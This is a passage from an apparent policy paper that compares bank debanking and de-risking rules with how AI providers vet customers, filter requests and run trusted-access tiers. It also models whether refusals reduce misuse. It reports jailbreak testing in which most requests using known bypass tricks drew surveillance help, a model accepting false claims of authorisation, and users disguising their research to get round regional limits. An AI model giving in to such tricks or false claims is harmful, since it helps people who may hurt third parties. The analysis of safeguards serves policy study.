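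In a 2017 survey for the Charity & Security Network, an association of non-profit groups, about two-thirds of American charities working abroad reported trouble with banks. Slow transfers were the most common complaint, and about 6 per cent had lost an account. For a group buying food in a war zone, a payment that arrives a month late may be nearly as bad as a refusal.

Banks in poorer countries depend on correspondent banks, which are larger foreign banks that make payments for them abroad. Rice, von Peter and Boar (2020), writing for the Bank for International Settlements, found that the number of active correspondents fell by about a fifth between 2011 and 2018, although the value of payments grew. The number fell more sharply in countries with weak controls on illicit money. That is roughly what the rules were meant to achieve, so not all of the decline is indiscriminate, but honest banks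 in those countries lose their correspondents along with careless ones.

Ordinary people usually face a different kind of screening, which protects the bank from losses. When someone applies for an account, banks consult consumer-reporting agencies such as ChexSystems and Early Warning Services, which record bounced cheques and unpaid overdraft fees. Sitaraman cites reports that a single entry can keep a person out of banking for five years. Some people learned only afterwards that a bank had closed their account, and then discovered that they had not caused the problem. Correcting a record is very difficult. Banks may also be using the lists to avoid customers who would earn them little, and the exclusions disproportionately affect Black applicants.

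The harm a listing does by itself is harder to establish. In *Bouncing Out of the Banking System* (2012), Campbell, Martínez-Jerez and Tufano studied accounts that banks had closed for repeated overdrafts. Closures were more common in counties with less wealth and education, and access to payday loans increased closures. People in those counties have trouble getting financial services for many reasons, so the study cannot show how many would have had an account without a list.

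The known gains look small against these costs. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities seize less than 1 per cent of laundered money. Europol, the EU's police agency, calculated in 2016 that European states ultimately confiscated about 1.1 per cent of criminal profits. Ronald Pol, in *Anti-money laundering: The world's least effective policy experiment?* (2020), estimated that the policy affects less than 0.1 per cent of criminal finances worldwide and that compliance costs more than a hundred times the sums recovered.

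These figures probably understate what the checks do. Estimates of criminal income are rough, and seizures do not include the proceeds of crimes that people gave up on because they could not bank the money. Nobody has a good estimate of how much crime the checks deter. Bank reports also help in cases that never lead to a seizure. The Government Accountability Office estimated in 2020 that over 72 per cent of staff at six federal law enforcement agencies had used them in investigations between 2015 and 2018. The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, found that for the median bank in its 2018 survey only about 4 per cent of suspicious-activity reports prompted any follow-up from law enforcement. Both findings can be true if investigators often search the whole database but need only a few of its reports.

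### Operation Choke Point and *NRA v. Vullo*

In 2013 the US Justice Department began Operation Choke Point, which tried to stop fraudulent merchants by investigating the banks and payment processors that handled their money. Critics linked the operation to a 2011 list from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits and supervises many smaller banks. The list named about 30 kinds of merchant as high risk, including both Ponzi schemes and lawful businesses such as ammunition dealers, tobacco sellers and payday lenders.

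The FDIC withdrew the list in 2014, and the Justice Department declared the operation over in 2017. The FDIC's inspector general concluded that the agency had played little part in the operation, but that the list had made some bankers think the agency wanted them to avoid those merchants. When penalties are as lopsided as those in the example, a supervisor's hint that a class of customer is risky may be enough to make a bank drop those customers, even without an order. Republicans on the House Financial Services Committee later issued a report calling the Biden administration's treatment of cryptocurrency businesses "Operation Chokepoint 2.0". The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, endorsed the report after the change of administration.

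The Supreme Court set a limit on such pressure in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024). Maria Vullo ran the New York department that regulates banks and insurers. After the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida, she published letters urging both industries to consider the reputational risk of dealing with the NRA and similar gun groups. The NRA alleged that she had also privately told the insurer Lloyd's she would overlook unrelated breaches of the law if it stopped insuring gun groups.

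The justices held unanimously that these allegations, if true, described a violation of the First Amendment. Officials may criticise a group and try to persuade others to shun it, but they may not use their regulatory power to coerce a company into punishing the group for its views. Some of the insurance the NRA promoted had broken New York law, but the Court said that this did not excuse coercion aimed at speech. In July 2025 an appeals court gave Vullo qualified immunity, which protects officials when the law was not clear when they acted.

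*Vullo* does not give anyone a right to a bank account. A bank that drops gun groups because its directors dislike guns does not violate the First Amendment, since the amendment restricts the government. The ruling also offers little protection to a coal company that loses its loan because officials dislike coal, unless the officials are punishing the company for something it said.

### Fair-access rules from 2021 to 2026

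A fair-access rule requires banks to judge customers individually instead of excluding whole categories of lawful customers. The OCC finalized one in January 2021, during the last weeks of the first Trump administration. It would have applied to national banks with more than $100 billion in assets and let them refuse a customer only under quantitative, impartial standards they had set in advance. The Biden administration soon put the rule on hold, according to Covington's *Executive Order Raises Temperature on Debanking Issues* (2025), and it never took effect.

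In August 2025, President Trump issued an executive order against "politicized or unlawful debanking". The term covers restricting services because of a customer's political or religious beliefs, or because of lawful business that the bank disfavours for political reasons (Legal 500, *OCC Releases Report On Large Bank "Debanking Activities"*, 2026). The order directed regulators to stop considering reputation risk, review banks' past conduct and have affected customers reinstated (Nelson and Moran, *Executive Order Briefing*, 2025).

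So far the federal rules that followed restrain regulators rather than banks. In April 2026 the OCC and the FDIC (2026) adopted a rule that forbids both agencies to criticise a bank over reputation risk. It also forbids them to encourage a bank to drop customers because of the customers' views, or solely because their lawful business is politically unpopular. The rule took effect on 9 June. The agencies had found from their records that supervisors' reputation ratings did not help predict which banks would fail after accounting for the banks' general financial ratings. The National Credit Union Administration adopted a similar rule in June. The Federal Reserve proposed one in February, and Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *OCC and FDIC Issue Reputational Risk Final Rule* (2026) described it in April as on track to be finalised. FinCEN's September statement listed final rules from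 only the other three agencies.

Congress could make the change harder for a later administration to undo by writing it into law. The R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter Supporting Financial Integrity and Regulation Management (FIRM) Act* urged the Senate in August 2026 to pass Senator Tim Scott's bill, which would remove reputation risk from bank supervision. The Fair Access to Banking Act, which Senator Kevin Cramer reintroduced in 2025, would go further by penalising large banks and card networks that refuse lawful customers.

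Florida forbids banks to refuse customers for their political opinions or religious beliefs and requires banks to attest each year that they comply. According to National Law Review's *OCC Final Report on Debanking Focuses on Subjective Risk Practices*, the OCC credits such state laws with prompting many banks to drop outright industry bans in 2023 and 2024. The banks replaced the bans with "heightened" risk labels and extra reviews, and the OCC could not rule out that a customer's industry still weighed heavily in the decision. A bank can comply with a ban on categorical refusals by putting the whole category through a slow and expensive review.

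The OCC published that report in October 2026, after examining nearly 100,000 complaints and about 420,000 pages of documents from the nine largest national banks. It found that between 2020 and September 2025 all nine had policies that could have limited access for lawful customers, including firearms makers, coal companies, tobacco sellers and cryptocurrency businesses. Smaller firms may have suffered most, since banks made exceptions to keep lucrative customers. Banks often explained little in the letters closing accounts, and the OCC said the secrecy of suspicious-activity reports could not fully account for this. The OCC did not find that any bank had used the Bank Secrecy Act as a pretext.

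*OCC Report Finds All Nine Largest National Banks Had Debanking Policies* (2026) quotes the Comptroller, Jonathan Gould, calling the OCC's report "irrefutable evidence" that the banks had discriminated. But the OCC did not say that the refusals were illegal, and it could not measure their full extent, so the number of people who lost service is unknown. Banking Dive quotes Adam Levitin, a law professor at Georgetown, calling the preliminary findings of December 2025 a "nothing burger" that showed extra scrutiny of some industries and no denials. His point about denials is now weaker, because the final report covers hundreds of individual decisions, including closures. He also thought the banks acted legally, and that view stands unless investigators show otherwise. Sheppard's *Federal Regulators Announce New Initiative To Investigate Debanking Practices* (2026) reports that on the day the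 OCC's final report came out, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said it would look for breaches of lending, credit-reporting and consumer-protection law.

Within two years, federal authorities punished TD Bank, one of the nine, for monitoring its customers too little and named it among banks that had restricted lawful customers too much. Mondaq's *OCC Releases Preliminary Findings from Debanking Investigation* describes banks as caught between obeying today's regulators and facing consequences for it later. A bank can make both mistakes, missing money launderers while shunning whole industries, but nobody has told banks how much of one mistake to accept to avoid the other.

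### Which lessons carry over to AI

De-risking is profitable whenever a company earns little from each customer, faces a large penalty for serving the wrong one and faces none for refusing the right one. An AI company could easily be in that position. If a court held it liable when a user built a weapon with its model, but it faced no penalty for locking out honest chemists, it would have a financial reason to lock out most chemists. Know-your-customer duties such as those the Commerce Department proposed for cloud companies in 2024 could similarly lead those companies to refuse small foreign customers. Lawmakers who want both safety and access would have to penalize wrongful refusals or pay for the checks that distinguish legitimate customers from dangerous ones.

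AI providers also have a reason for secrecy, because a detailed explanation can teach an abuser how to avoid detection. Following the banking rule, a provider could tell a banned customer which requests, on which dates, led to the ban, but keep its detection methods and any report to the police confidential. The three-person security firm could then reply that the hospital had hired it to write the attack code.

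Sharing lists of banned users among AI companies would call for particular caution, because one company's mistake would shut a customer out of all of them, just as a wrong entry at ChexSystems can shut someone out of many banks. The Fair Credit Reporting Act at least entitles consumers to see and dispute what agencies like ChexSystems hold about them. But it protects individuals in their personal dealings, so it would probably not help a security firm on an AI blacklist.

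A fair-access rule for AI would have less legal and institutional support than one for banks. National banks hold government charters, deposit insurance protects their customers' money, and the law charges the OCC with ensuring fair access to their services. These privileges give the public a claim on banks that it does not have on AI developers. Banks also have supervisors, who were able to demand 420,000 pages of internal documents to find out how banks chose their customers. Customers who suspect that an AI company's stated reason for refusing them is a pretext have no comparable supervisor to ask.

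Regulators also cannot simply apply the case against reputation risk to AI. In banking, they had decades of ratings and bank failures to test it on, and the question was whether a customer might endanger the bank. A dangerous AI capability mostly puts people outside the company at risk, and the provider may be unharmed after helping a customer hurt them. Few records exist that would show which customers are likely to cause such harm.

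## How AI and cloud providers check customers, refuse requests and end access

No American regulator tells AI companies how to screen their customers, so each company writes its own rules. Anthropic and OpenAI publish many of theirs. Customers of either company encounter the controls in roughly the same order: checks at sign-up, limits on location and ownership, a usage policy, refusals trained into the model, separate filters, and sometimes a review that ends with the loss of the account.

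### Opening an account

An ordinary account requires little proof. Under Anthropic's *Age assurance on Claude*, new users confirm that they are at least 18, and the company asks for evidence only if it detects signs that someone is younger.

Identity checks come later, and only for some customers. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes verification prompts that appear when a customer tries to use certain capabilities, or during routine checks. An individual must present a physical passport, driving licence or national identity card and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation also gives its legal name, address and registration number. A contractor, Persona, holds the images, which Anthropic can consult if, for example, someone appeals. These documents show who a customer is but reveal little about what the customer plans to do. A bank would ask about that at the start,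 but the provider of a hosted model can wait because it will see the customer's requests.

Some providers also restrict access by location. Anthropic does not sell its services in China, and RTÉ reports that OpenAI's products are also unavailable there, although some people in China reach American chatbots through VPNs, which hide a user's location. In September 2025, Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) extended the restriction to any organisation, wherever it operates, whose ownership puts it under the control of a country where Anthropic does not sell. This includes any company more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in those countries.

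A Singapore software firm that is 60 per cent owned by a Beijing company loses access to Claude, even for bookkeeping. If the stake were 40 per cent, the firm would be below the ownership threshold, but Anthropic could still exclude it if the stake gave Beijing control. Banks ask about owners so that they can check them, but under Anthropic's rule there is nothing further to check once the ownership is clear.

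Anthropic's first reason was security, because Chinese law can compel a company to share data or help the intelligence services, whatever its employees want. Its second reason was at least partly commercial. Chinese-owned companies could use Claude to improve their own AI through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, and then compete with American technology companies.

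### Usage policies, refusals and filters

A usage policy lists what customers may not do. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) compared the policies of 30 developers and counted 127 different restrictions. Anthropic's policy contained 69 of them, and the startup Writer's contained 14. Harassment was restricted in 26 policies, but surveillance in only seven. The developers alone decided what to forbid, and they rarely explained how they enforced their policies. Some used them to keep out competitors or whole industries. Chinese developers have less freedom, since their regulators specify 31 risks that a provider must prohibit, including attempts to subvert state power. The comparison dates from April 2024, so policies will have changed since.

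Developers also train their models to refuse requests that break the policy. These refusals depend on how the model interprets the conversation, so customers may be able to avoid them by lying. In September 2026 Anthropic released a new model in two forms. Claude Fable 5.1, for the general public, has extra safeguards against dangerous uses in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, while Claude Mythos 5.1, for vetted customers, has looser ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.1 accepts claims of authorisation that it cannot verify somewhat more readily than the company's earlier Opus 5. A security firm might therefore get the model's help by falsely saying that a hospital had hired it.

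Anthropic therefore adds filters that work separately from the model's judgement. For cybersecurity, a small program called a probe monitors the model's internal activity during every conversation and flags anything related to hacking. A second AI model, trained as a classifier, examines flagged conversations, and the system combines both results to decide whether to block the request. On most of Anthropic's products, a blocked request goes to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so the customer still gets an answer, though a weaker one.

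Anyone can use Fable 5.1 to search source code for flaws. It does not search compiled programs, the machine-readable form in which companies distribute software, because attackers are more likely than defenders to lack the source code. It also blocks requests to turn a flaw into a working attack. The three-person security firm, which has the source code of the hospital's program, could use Fable 5.1 to list the program's flaws but not to write the attack code.

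### Reviewing and closing accounts

Some evidence of misuse comes from users' requests. In February 2025, OpenAI banned accounts it linked to China whose users had asked ChatGPT to debug a tool for spotting human-rights protests on social media. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (Hussain, 2026) cites this case as a sign of practical risk.

Providers can also end access on circumstantial evidence. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* reports that in 2026 Anthropic cut off users who had got round its regional limits and disguised the purpose of their work, though it did not know whether they were trying to make a weapon. Anthropic acted on something similar to the "honest doubt" about Hamilton's business that was enough for Western Union in 1940, but far more was at stake than illegal bets.

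The companies' terms give them wide latitude to restrict or end access. In its biology programme, OpenAI may take any action it considers necessary "in its sole discretion", including suspending or ending access without a refund. Anthropic reserves the same discretion to narrow or withdraw access to its cybersecurity programme if it sees activity that breaks its policies. By default, customers in that programme must let Anthropic store their data so that it can check for misuse, and staff review activity flagged by automated systems. Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service through which companies use AI models, does not yet support this human review, so most Bedrock customers cannot join.

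### Trusted access for cybersecurity

By May 2025, Anthropic was exempting some users from its filters after its staff had manually reviewed each organisation's legitimacy, compliance and information security. The practice became much more prominent in April 2026 with Project Glasswing. Anthropic thought its Mythos Preview model was too dangerous to release publicly, so it gave selected companies access to find and fix flaws in important software. Fortune (2026) lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and Nvidia among the partners, along with about 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

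By June the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic added about 150 organisations, each of which had to meet its security requirements. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reports that Anthropic declined to name the new members, so a company left out could not compare itself with those admitted.

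Anthropic has since opened applications to a much wider group. Its Cyber Verification Program gained three tiers in October, and Glasswing members move into the highest tier without a new review for current models. OpenAI runs a similar programme called Daybreak. The table shows the tiers as Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) and OpenAI described them in late 2026.

| Tier | Who can apply | What it unlocks | Main evidence or checks |
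|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Malware analysis, incident response, confirming that a flaw is real | Identity or business check; description of the work |
| Anthropic Red Team Access | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Authorised break-in tests and writing attack code | Accreditation or a record of testing; background checks; stricter account security |
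| Anthropic Specialized Access | Organisations, for up to 25 users | Tests of systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Proof of authority to test; a list of tasks that the lower tier blocks |
| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Organisations and individuals | Fewer refusals on several general models for defensive work | Identity check; individuals also need a physical security key |
| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Organisations, with a few exceptions | Specialised cyber models; fewer refusals on the strongest general models | Separate approval and stronger verification |

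The three-person security firm would need Anthropic's Red Team tier to get attack code. If it had neither accreditation nor recent public credit for finding a flaw, Anthropic would ask for a business registration at least a year old, public information about its testing services, two testers with recognised certificates, and a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past 12 months. The hospital's contract would meet the last requirement. The firm would fail because it has no public information about its services, but a page on its website describing them might be enough, and it could reapply after seven days. It would then need separate approval to use the model on a client's systems.

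These criteria are demanding for a tiny firm, but it can at least find out which ones it doesn't meet. OpenAI's criteria are vaguer. It weighs identity, risk, intended use and the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", and paying for a contract does not guarantee approval. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* (2026) reports that individual applicants go through a government ID check and a KYC check.

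Anthropic also published reasons in October for turning organisations away. It considers whether a government could compel an organisation to hand over its access, and is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. The companies make most of these decisions themselves, although the US government takes part in reviews for Specialized Access. OpenAI also told the government who was taking part in the GPT-5.6 preview, according to *OpenAI acquiesces to White House worries about GPT 5.6* (Combs, 2026).

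### Trusted access for biology

In biology, programmes to vet researchers have lagged behind the filters that block their questions. In August 2026 Anthropic said that its Fable models would continue to block professional biology and drug-development questions, because the same knowledge can help someone make a weapon. It also said that it had enrolled the first participants in an access programme it was developing with the US government. In September it still expected to open enrolment to scientists "soon". Drug researchers outside that first group had to use a weaker model, whatever their credentials.

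OpenAI has moved from private arrangements towards an open application form. Its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* was for selected institutions with service agreements, and they had to ask their account representative for an application. Under *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, an organisation applies online. It must prove its identity, show that its research purpose fits its institutional mission, name someone to watch for misuse by its staff, and report any suspected misuse within 24 hours.

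OpenAI has a separate model, GPT-Rosalind, for the most advanced life-science work. The Decoder's *OpenAI is giving away its life sciences AI model* reports that OpenAI gives it free to selected developers and governments working on pandemic preparedness. For that project, OpenAI is choosing partners whose work it wants to promote as well as excluding people it considers a risk.

### How often the safeguards make mistakes

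When Fable 5 came out in June 2026, Anthropic said that its safeguards triggered in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions on average, and sometimes caught harmless requests. A rate near 5 per cent would still affect many honest people, because attackers are rare. If one session in every 10,000 comes from somebody dangerous, and the safeguards trigger in 500 of the 10,000, at least 499 of those 500 sessions come from people who mean no harm.

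Anthropic has since made the filters more precise. In August, it reported that a revised biology filter diverted about 85 per cent fewer requests to the weaker model in company tests. Fable 5.1's cyber filters, released the following month, produced 60 per cent fewer false positives than their predecessors. They also flagged every kind of harmful request in the company's test set so reliably that the test could no longer measure improvement. Anthropic says bypassing them is extremely difficult but possible.

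The false-positive figures leave out many frustrated customers because Anthropic counts only the blocks it did not intend. If an honest tester asks Fable 5.1 for attack code, the filter blocks the request on purpose, so the refusal counts as a success. A court applying a duty to serve would probably start by asking whether there was a good reason to refuse that tester.

Trained refusals show a similar trade-off. Anthropic's Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests in a coding tool much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but Anthropic found that it also refused more harmless ones. Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive subjects, but it gave undesirable answers to harmful ones somewhat more often than other recent Claude models did.

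Independent testing shows that some harmful requests still succeed in areas that the companies guard less closely. Between March and May 2026, Hussain sent ChatGPT's public website 55 plainly worded requests for help with surveillance and received substantive guidance on 33. Another 55 requests used known tricks for getting round refusals, and 40 of those succeeded. Some answers began with a refusal but then gave the instructions. Hussain developed the requests by trying them on ChatGPT and meant them to show what harmful answers look like, so 33 out of 55 is not an estimate of how often ChatGPT helps would-be spies. Some of the requests, such as one for code that recognises faces across several cameras, could also come from people with ordinary jobs.

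### Checks on cloud customers

Cloud companies usually cannot see what their customers are computing, so proposals for checking them focus on who they are and how much computing power they use. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed making American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report any who trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. The department had not issued a final rule by January 2025, when President Trump revoked one of the two executive orders behind the proposal. US export controls restrict sales of advanced chips to countries such as China, and the Remote Access Security Act would extend these controls to foreigners who rent the chips over the internet. The House of Representatives passed the bill in 2024 and a new version in January 2026.

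A scheme by Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, would make quantity the trigger. They want governments to be able to halt the training of very powerful models, and KYC checks on buyers of computing power are one of the eleven mechanisms they propose. They mention 10²⁵ calculations for a training run, and 10²⁰ calculations a second for a cluster of chips, as figures that regulatory proposals often use. A cluster of that size, running at full speed, would reach the training limit in little more than a day:

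10²⁵ ÷ 10²⁰ = 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours

A startup renting eight chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ calculations a second, would take about 40 years to reach this threshold. A check that began there would therefore affect almost no cloud customers, whereas the Commerce proposal would have applied even to foreign customers with small accounts. But the threshold would need constant revision, since better training methods let developers build an equally capable model with less computing power. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that an expert panel make the revisions, guided by tests of what models can do. A customer could also avoid the check by splitting the work between cloud companies, unless the companies shared records. The checks would not affect the security firm, because it needs only an existing model.

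### What a nondiscrimination duty would change

A nondiscrimination duty would allow many of these steps. Anthropic forbids extortion and mass destruction of data at every tier, and its general filters apply to everyone who has not been vetted. Identity checks resemble the paperwork railways require for chlorine shipments, as long as every customer seeking the same capability faces the same check. The block on professional biology would mostly be allowed too, because it treated nearly all biologists the same way. Only a duty to serve would require Anthropic to explain why the block had to be so broad.

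A duty to serve would still allow vetting where the criteria relate to the danger. A firm with certified testers and a client's contract differs from an anonymous account in a way that matters for attack code, so a court could reasonably find that they are not "like" customers. It would be harder to distinguish the firm from an independent tester with the same certificates and contract, whom Anthropic excludes from the Red Team tier for being an individual. OpenAI's interest in whether applicants strengthen the wider field would be even harder to defend, because a trustworthy customer might contribute nothing to the field. A company that kept "sole discretion" over such decisions would have to show that it used that discretion consistently.

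The ownership ban would be harder to defend because it depends on who owns the customer, regardless of what the customer wants to do. Anthropic could answer that a company whose parent must obey Chinese intelligence law is a different kind of customer, and that nobody can see what the parent does with the answers. That is a serious argument for withholding help with attack code or advanced biology, but a weaker one for withholding help with bookkeeping. The wish to keep Chinese companies from competing would not help Anthropic's case at all. A narrower rule could withhold the dangerous capabilities and forbid distillation by any customer, Chinese or American.

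Selective release raises the same problem among companies that nobody suspects of wrongdoing. CrowdStrike got Mythos Preview in April, but a smaller security company that was not on the list did not. Giving defenders time to repair flaws before attackers could find them was a good reason for Anthropic to start small, but not a reason to put one security company ahead of another. A regulator could ask for published criteria, or a date by which similar firms could apply.

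The provider's own products would also count as customers under Ramzanali and Rajan's draft bill. In September, Anthropic was offering Claude Security, a scanner that runs on Mythos 5.1, to all its enterprise customers. A month later, other companies in the verification programme still could not apply to sell products built on their access. By December, Anthropic was accepting applications for defensive products whose users cannot direct the model or see its raw answers. Competitors that wanted to let their customers question the model directly still could not apply.

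## Whether refusals reduce misuse when other providers will serve

If Anthropic refuses to write attack code for the three-person security firm, the firm can download an open-weight model and use that instead. So can a gang that wants to extort the hospital. If the gang gets equally good code that way, the refusal protects nobody, and a law forbidding such refusals would do little damage. If the gang gives up or ends up with code that doesn't work, the refusal protects the hospital.

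An open-access mandate would add whatever harm refusals now prevent. The amount depends on whether refused users switch to another provider, an open-weight model or another method.

One provider's refusals may do little to reduce misuse, because a customer it turns away can go to a competitor. But a duty to serve everyone would bind many providers at once. If all of them had been refusing, the duty could add a lot of harm, even though each company's refusals prevented almost nothing on their own.

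### A model with invented numbers

Suppose 100 people ask a hosted model for help with a harmful project, and each would do one unit of harm with its help. Answering everyone would lead to 100 units of harm. These figures are invented.

Suppose a provider refuses 100 people who would each have used its AI system to do one unit of harm. If 30 give up and 70 move to a substitute that is 60 per cent as effective, those 70 do 70 × 0.6 = 42 units of harm, so the refusals avoid 58. If the substitute is 95 per cent as effective, they do 66.5 units and the refusals avoid 33.5.

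That comparison is too kind to refusals, because it assumes that a provider who answers will then look away. A hosted-model provider can also answer, watch what the customer does next, and close the account or call the police. If monitoring would stop 20 of the 100 projects, serving leads to 80 units of harm. The gain from refusing falls to 38 units with the weaker substitute and 13.5 with the better one. In general, if monitoring would stop a share *m* of the projects, a share *s* of refused users move elsewhere, and the substitute has effectiveness *e*:

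Harm avoided per 100 attempts = 100 × [(1 − *m*) − (*s* × *e*)]

Refusing can increase harm. If 90 of the 100 moved to the better substitute, they would do 85.5 units of harm, 5.5 more than if the provider had served and monitored them.

Refusals also burden honest users. Suppose the same rule turns away 400 honest requests whose combined value is equal to that of preventing 40 units of harm. Honest users can switch providers too, and those who do lose only the difference in quality.

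| | Substitute 60% as effective | Substitute 95% as effective |
|---|---|---|
| Harm if the provider refuses | 42 | 66.5 |
| Harm if it serves and monitors | 80 | 80 |
| Harm avoided by refusing | 38 | 13.5 |
| Cost to honest users if 70% of them move | 23.2 | 13.4 |
| Balance | 14.8 | 0.1 |
| Cost to honest users if 30% of them move | 32.8 | 28.6 |
| Balance | 5.2 | −15.1 |

The better the substitute available from another provider, the less harm a refusal prevents and the less it burdens honest users, so a refusal can have almost no effect on either. Refusals do the most damage when criminals find the substitute easily and honest users don't.

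### Who gets delayed

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, builds a formal model around that difference. The paper is about whether a company should publish an AI model's weights, but its reasoning about substitutes also applies to refusals. Each group finds an adequate substitute at a random time, with a constant yearly rate λ, so it waits 1/λ years on average. Commey's illustrative baseline gives well-resourced adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, a rate of 0.95, or an average wait of just over a year. Defenders such as small security teams have a rate of 0.70 and wait nearly a year and a half on average.

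The chance that a group still has no substitute after *t* years is e^(−λ*t*). Lifting the restriction helps only those who would otherwise still be waiting, so after one year it adds, on average:

Adversaries: e^(−0.95) ≈ 0.39 of the capability

Defenders: e^(−0.70) ≈ 0.50 of the capability

If adversaries and defenders find a model equally useful, restricting it does more to hold back the group that finds substitutes more slowly. For example, if adversaries find substitutes at a rate of 0.2 and defenders at a rate of 1.5, lifting the restriction helps adversaries 3.7 times as much as defenders.

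A third group, opportunistic attackers, would use a dangerous capability if it were easy to get but won't go to much trouble. They hardly ever turn to another provider when refused, so a restriction keeps almost all of the capability from them. Much of the case for refusing is based on its effect on this group.

Commey compared four policies across 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Publishing the weights with default safeguards was best in 43.6 per cent of them, giving selected defenders early access before publishing in 31.3 per cent, permanent controlled access in 18.3 per cent, and publishing with minimal restrictions in 6.8 per cent. Permanent control did best where opportunistic misuse was severe and adversaries were slow to find substitutes. These percentages are not probabilities. When Commey widened the ranges of the assumptions, permanent control's share rose to 32.3 per cent, and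 when he narrowed them it fell to 7.7 per cent.

A duty to serve would be less drastic than publishing the weights, because the provider could still monitor customers and withdraw a capability that proved too dangerous.

### What raising the cost of access achieves

A refusal usually makes a capability harder to get rather than impossible, since the refused user has to find, set up and learn another tool. Two reports from RAND, an American research institute, examine what happens when policy creates such obstacles.

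*The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026) describes actors who compare the value of a capability with the cost of acquiring it. Once somebody has demonstrated the capability, reproducing it becomes cheaper as hardware and algorithms improve and knowledge spreads. More actors then find it worth acquiring, and the gap widens between the number who want it and the number the authorities will tolerate. Controls can therefore weaken without any change in the rules, because the authorities must watch more and more people and the regime fails if they cannot sustain the burden.

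A calculation with invented numbers shows why controls of this kind delay access only for a limited time. Suppose a capability costs $8 million to reproduce today, and the cost halves every year. A group prepared to spend $1 million will have it in three years. If a control doubles the cost, the group has to wait four years, and if it quadruples the cost, five. Each doubling adds one year of delay. A control has no effect on a group that could already afford the higher price, or on one that would never have paid the lower price. Sytsma likewise finds that these tools matter for actors near the margin.

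Sytsma recommends using the time to protect the other things an attacker needs, such as materials and laboratory equipment for a biological weapon, because these may stay scarce after the models become common. He also favours enforcement methods whose cost rises slowly as the number of actors grows.

RAND's *Buying Time Against AI Proliferation* (2026) examines how users choose between channels that society can monitor and channels it cannot. Users respond to the relative cost of each, so a policy can steer them towards the monitored channel, make little difference, or speed up uncontrolled proliferation.

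An identity check can backfire by driving customers to models that providers can't monitor. Suppose a small company would pay $20,000 a year for a hosted model and $25,000 to run an open-weight model on its own machines. A new identity check adds $8,000 in paperwork, which raises the cost of the hosted model to $28,000, so the company switches to running its own. If running its own model had cost $40,000, the company would have stayed and the provider would have learned who it was. The authorities could also keep the company on the hosted model by making the paperwork cheaper or self-hosting more expensive. Once the company has bought its machines, though, dropping the check may not bring it back.

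Some money transmitters made a similar move when they turned to cash couriers after losing their bank accounts.

### Giving defenders a head start

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models Anthropic's early release of Mythos Preview to selected companies as a game. A defender has to find a flaw, write a patch, test it, release it, and wait for users to install it. An attacker only has to find the flaw and write code that exploits it, or work backwards from the released patch to the flaw. The defender has more steps to complete, so a tool that speeds up both sides equally doesn't remove the attacker's advantage.

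In the model, giving both sides each new system from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview raised the frequency of attacks from 0.27 to 0.34 and left the defender hardly better off. Giving Mythos Preview to the defender while the attacker still had Opus 4.6 lowered the frequency to 0.26. Giving defenders early access was the best policy in 80 to 95 per cent of simulations, depending on the pair of AI systems. For Mythos Preview, with two flaws to fix, the best early-access period was 24 weeks.

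The speeds in the model are informed guesses from a panel of five simulated security experts, all running on GPT-5.1. A bigger problem is that the model assumes the attacker stays a generation behind for the whole period. Attackers can look for a substitute while they wait, and if they find one after four months, the wait no longer protects anyone in the last six weeks.

Commey's model allows for this. The chance that defenders have their protection in place before adversaries find a substitute, given as long as they like, is:

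Defenders' speed ÷ (defenders' speed + adversaries' speed)

In the baseline, defenders take about five months on average and adversaries just over a year, which gives defenders about a 72 per cent chance of finishing first. If defenders take two years and adversaries three months, the chance is one in nine, and extending the early-access period cannot improve it. An early-access scheme therefore needs evidence about how fast its members fix flaws. Mozilla used early access to Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 flaws in the Firefox browser, which is a good sign. But Mozilla controls Firefox's updates, whereas a hospital has to wait for its supplier's patch and then find a time to install it.

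Defenders also need a reason to use their head start. *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) models a bank and an attacker both searching the bank's software for unknown flaws. The bank repairs each flaw it finds, but the attacker needs only one to breach the software. In the model, early access gives the bank time to find and repair flaws, and liability for a breach determines how hard it works at this.

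Making a bank liable for only part of the harm from a breach can be better than making it liable for all of it. If the attacker expects the bank to repair its flaws quickly, he will attack sooner, and the bank may spend more on extra defence than that defence saves. A longer head start with the model strengthens the case for full liability, because the bank can act on the incentive while the attacker is still shut out. If delaying everyone else's access is costly, a shorter head start with partial liability may be preferable. Depending on these costs, the best policy can be to withhold the model, stage its release or release it to everyone immediately. When AI makes both sides better at searching for flaws, staged access is best in more situations, but the head start need not be longer.

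A strict duty to serve would rule out any head start, since the provider would have to sell to everyone from the first day. A nondiscrimination duty might allow one if the law accepted that a company maintaining widely used software is not in the same position as an ordinary customer.

### How far behind the substitutes are

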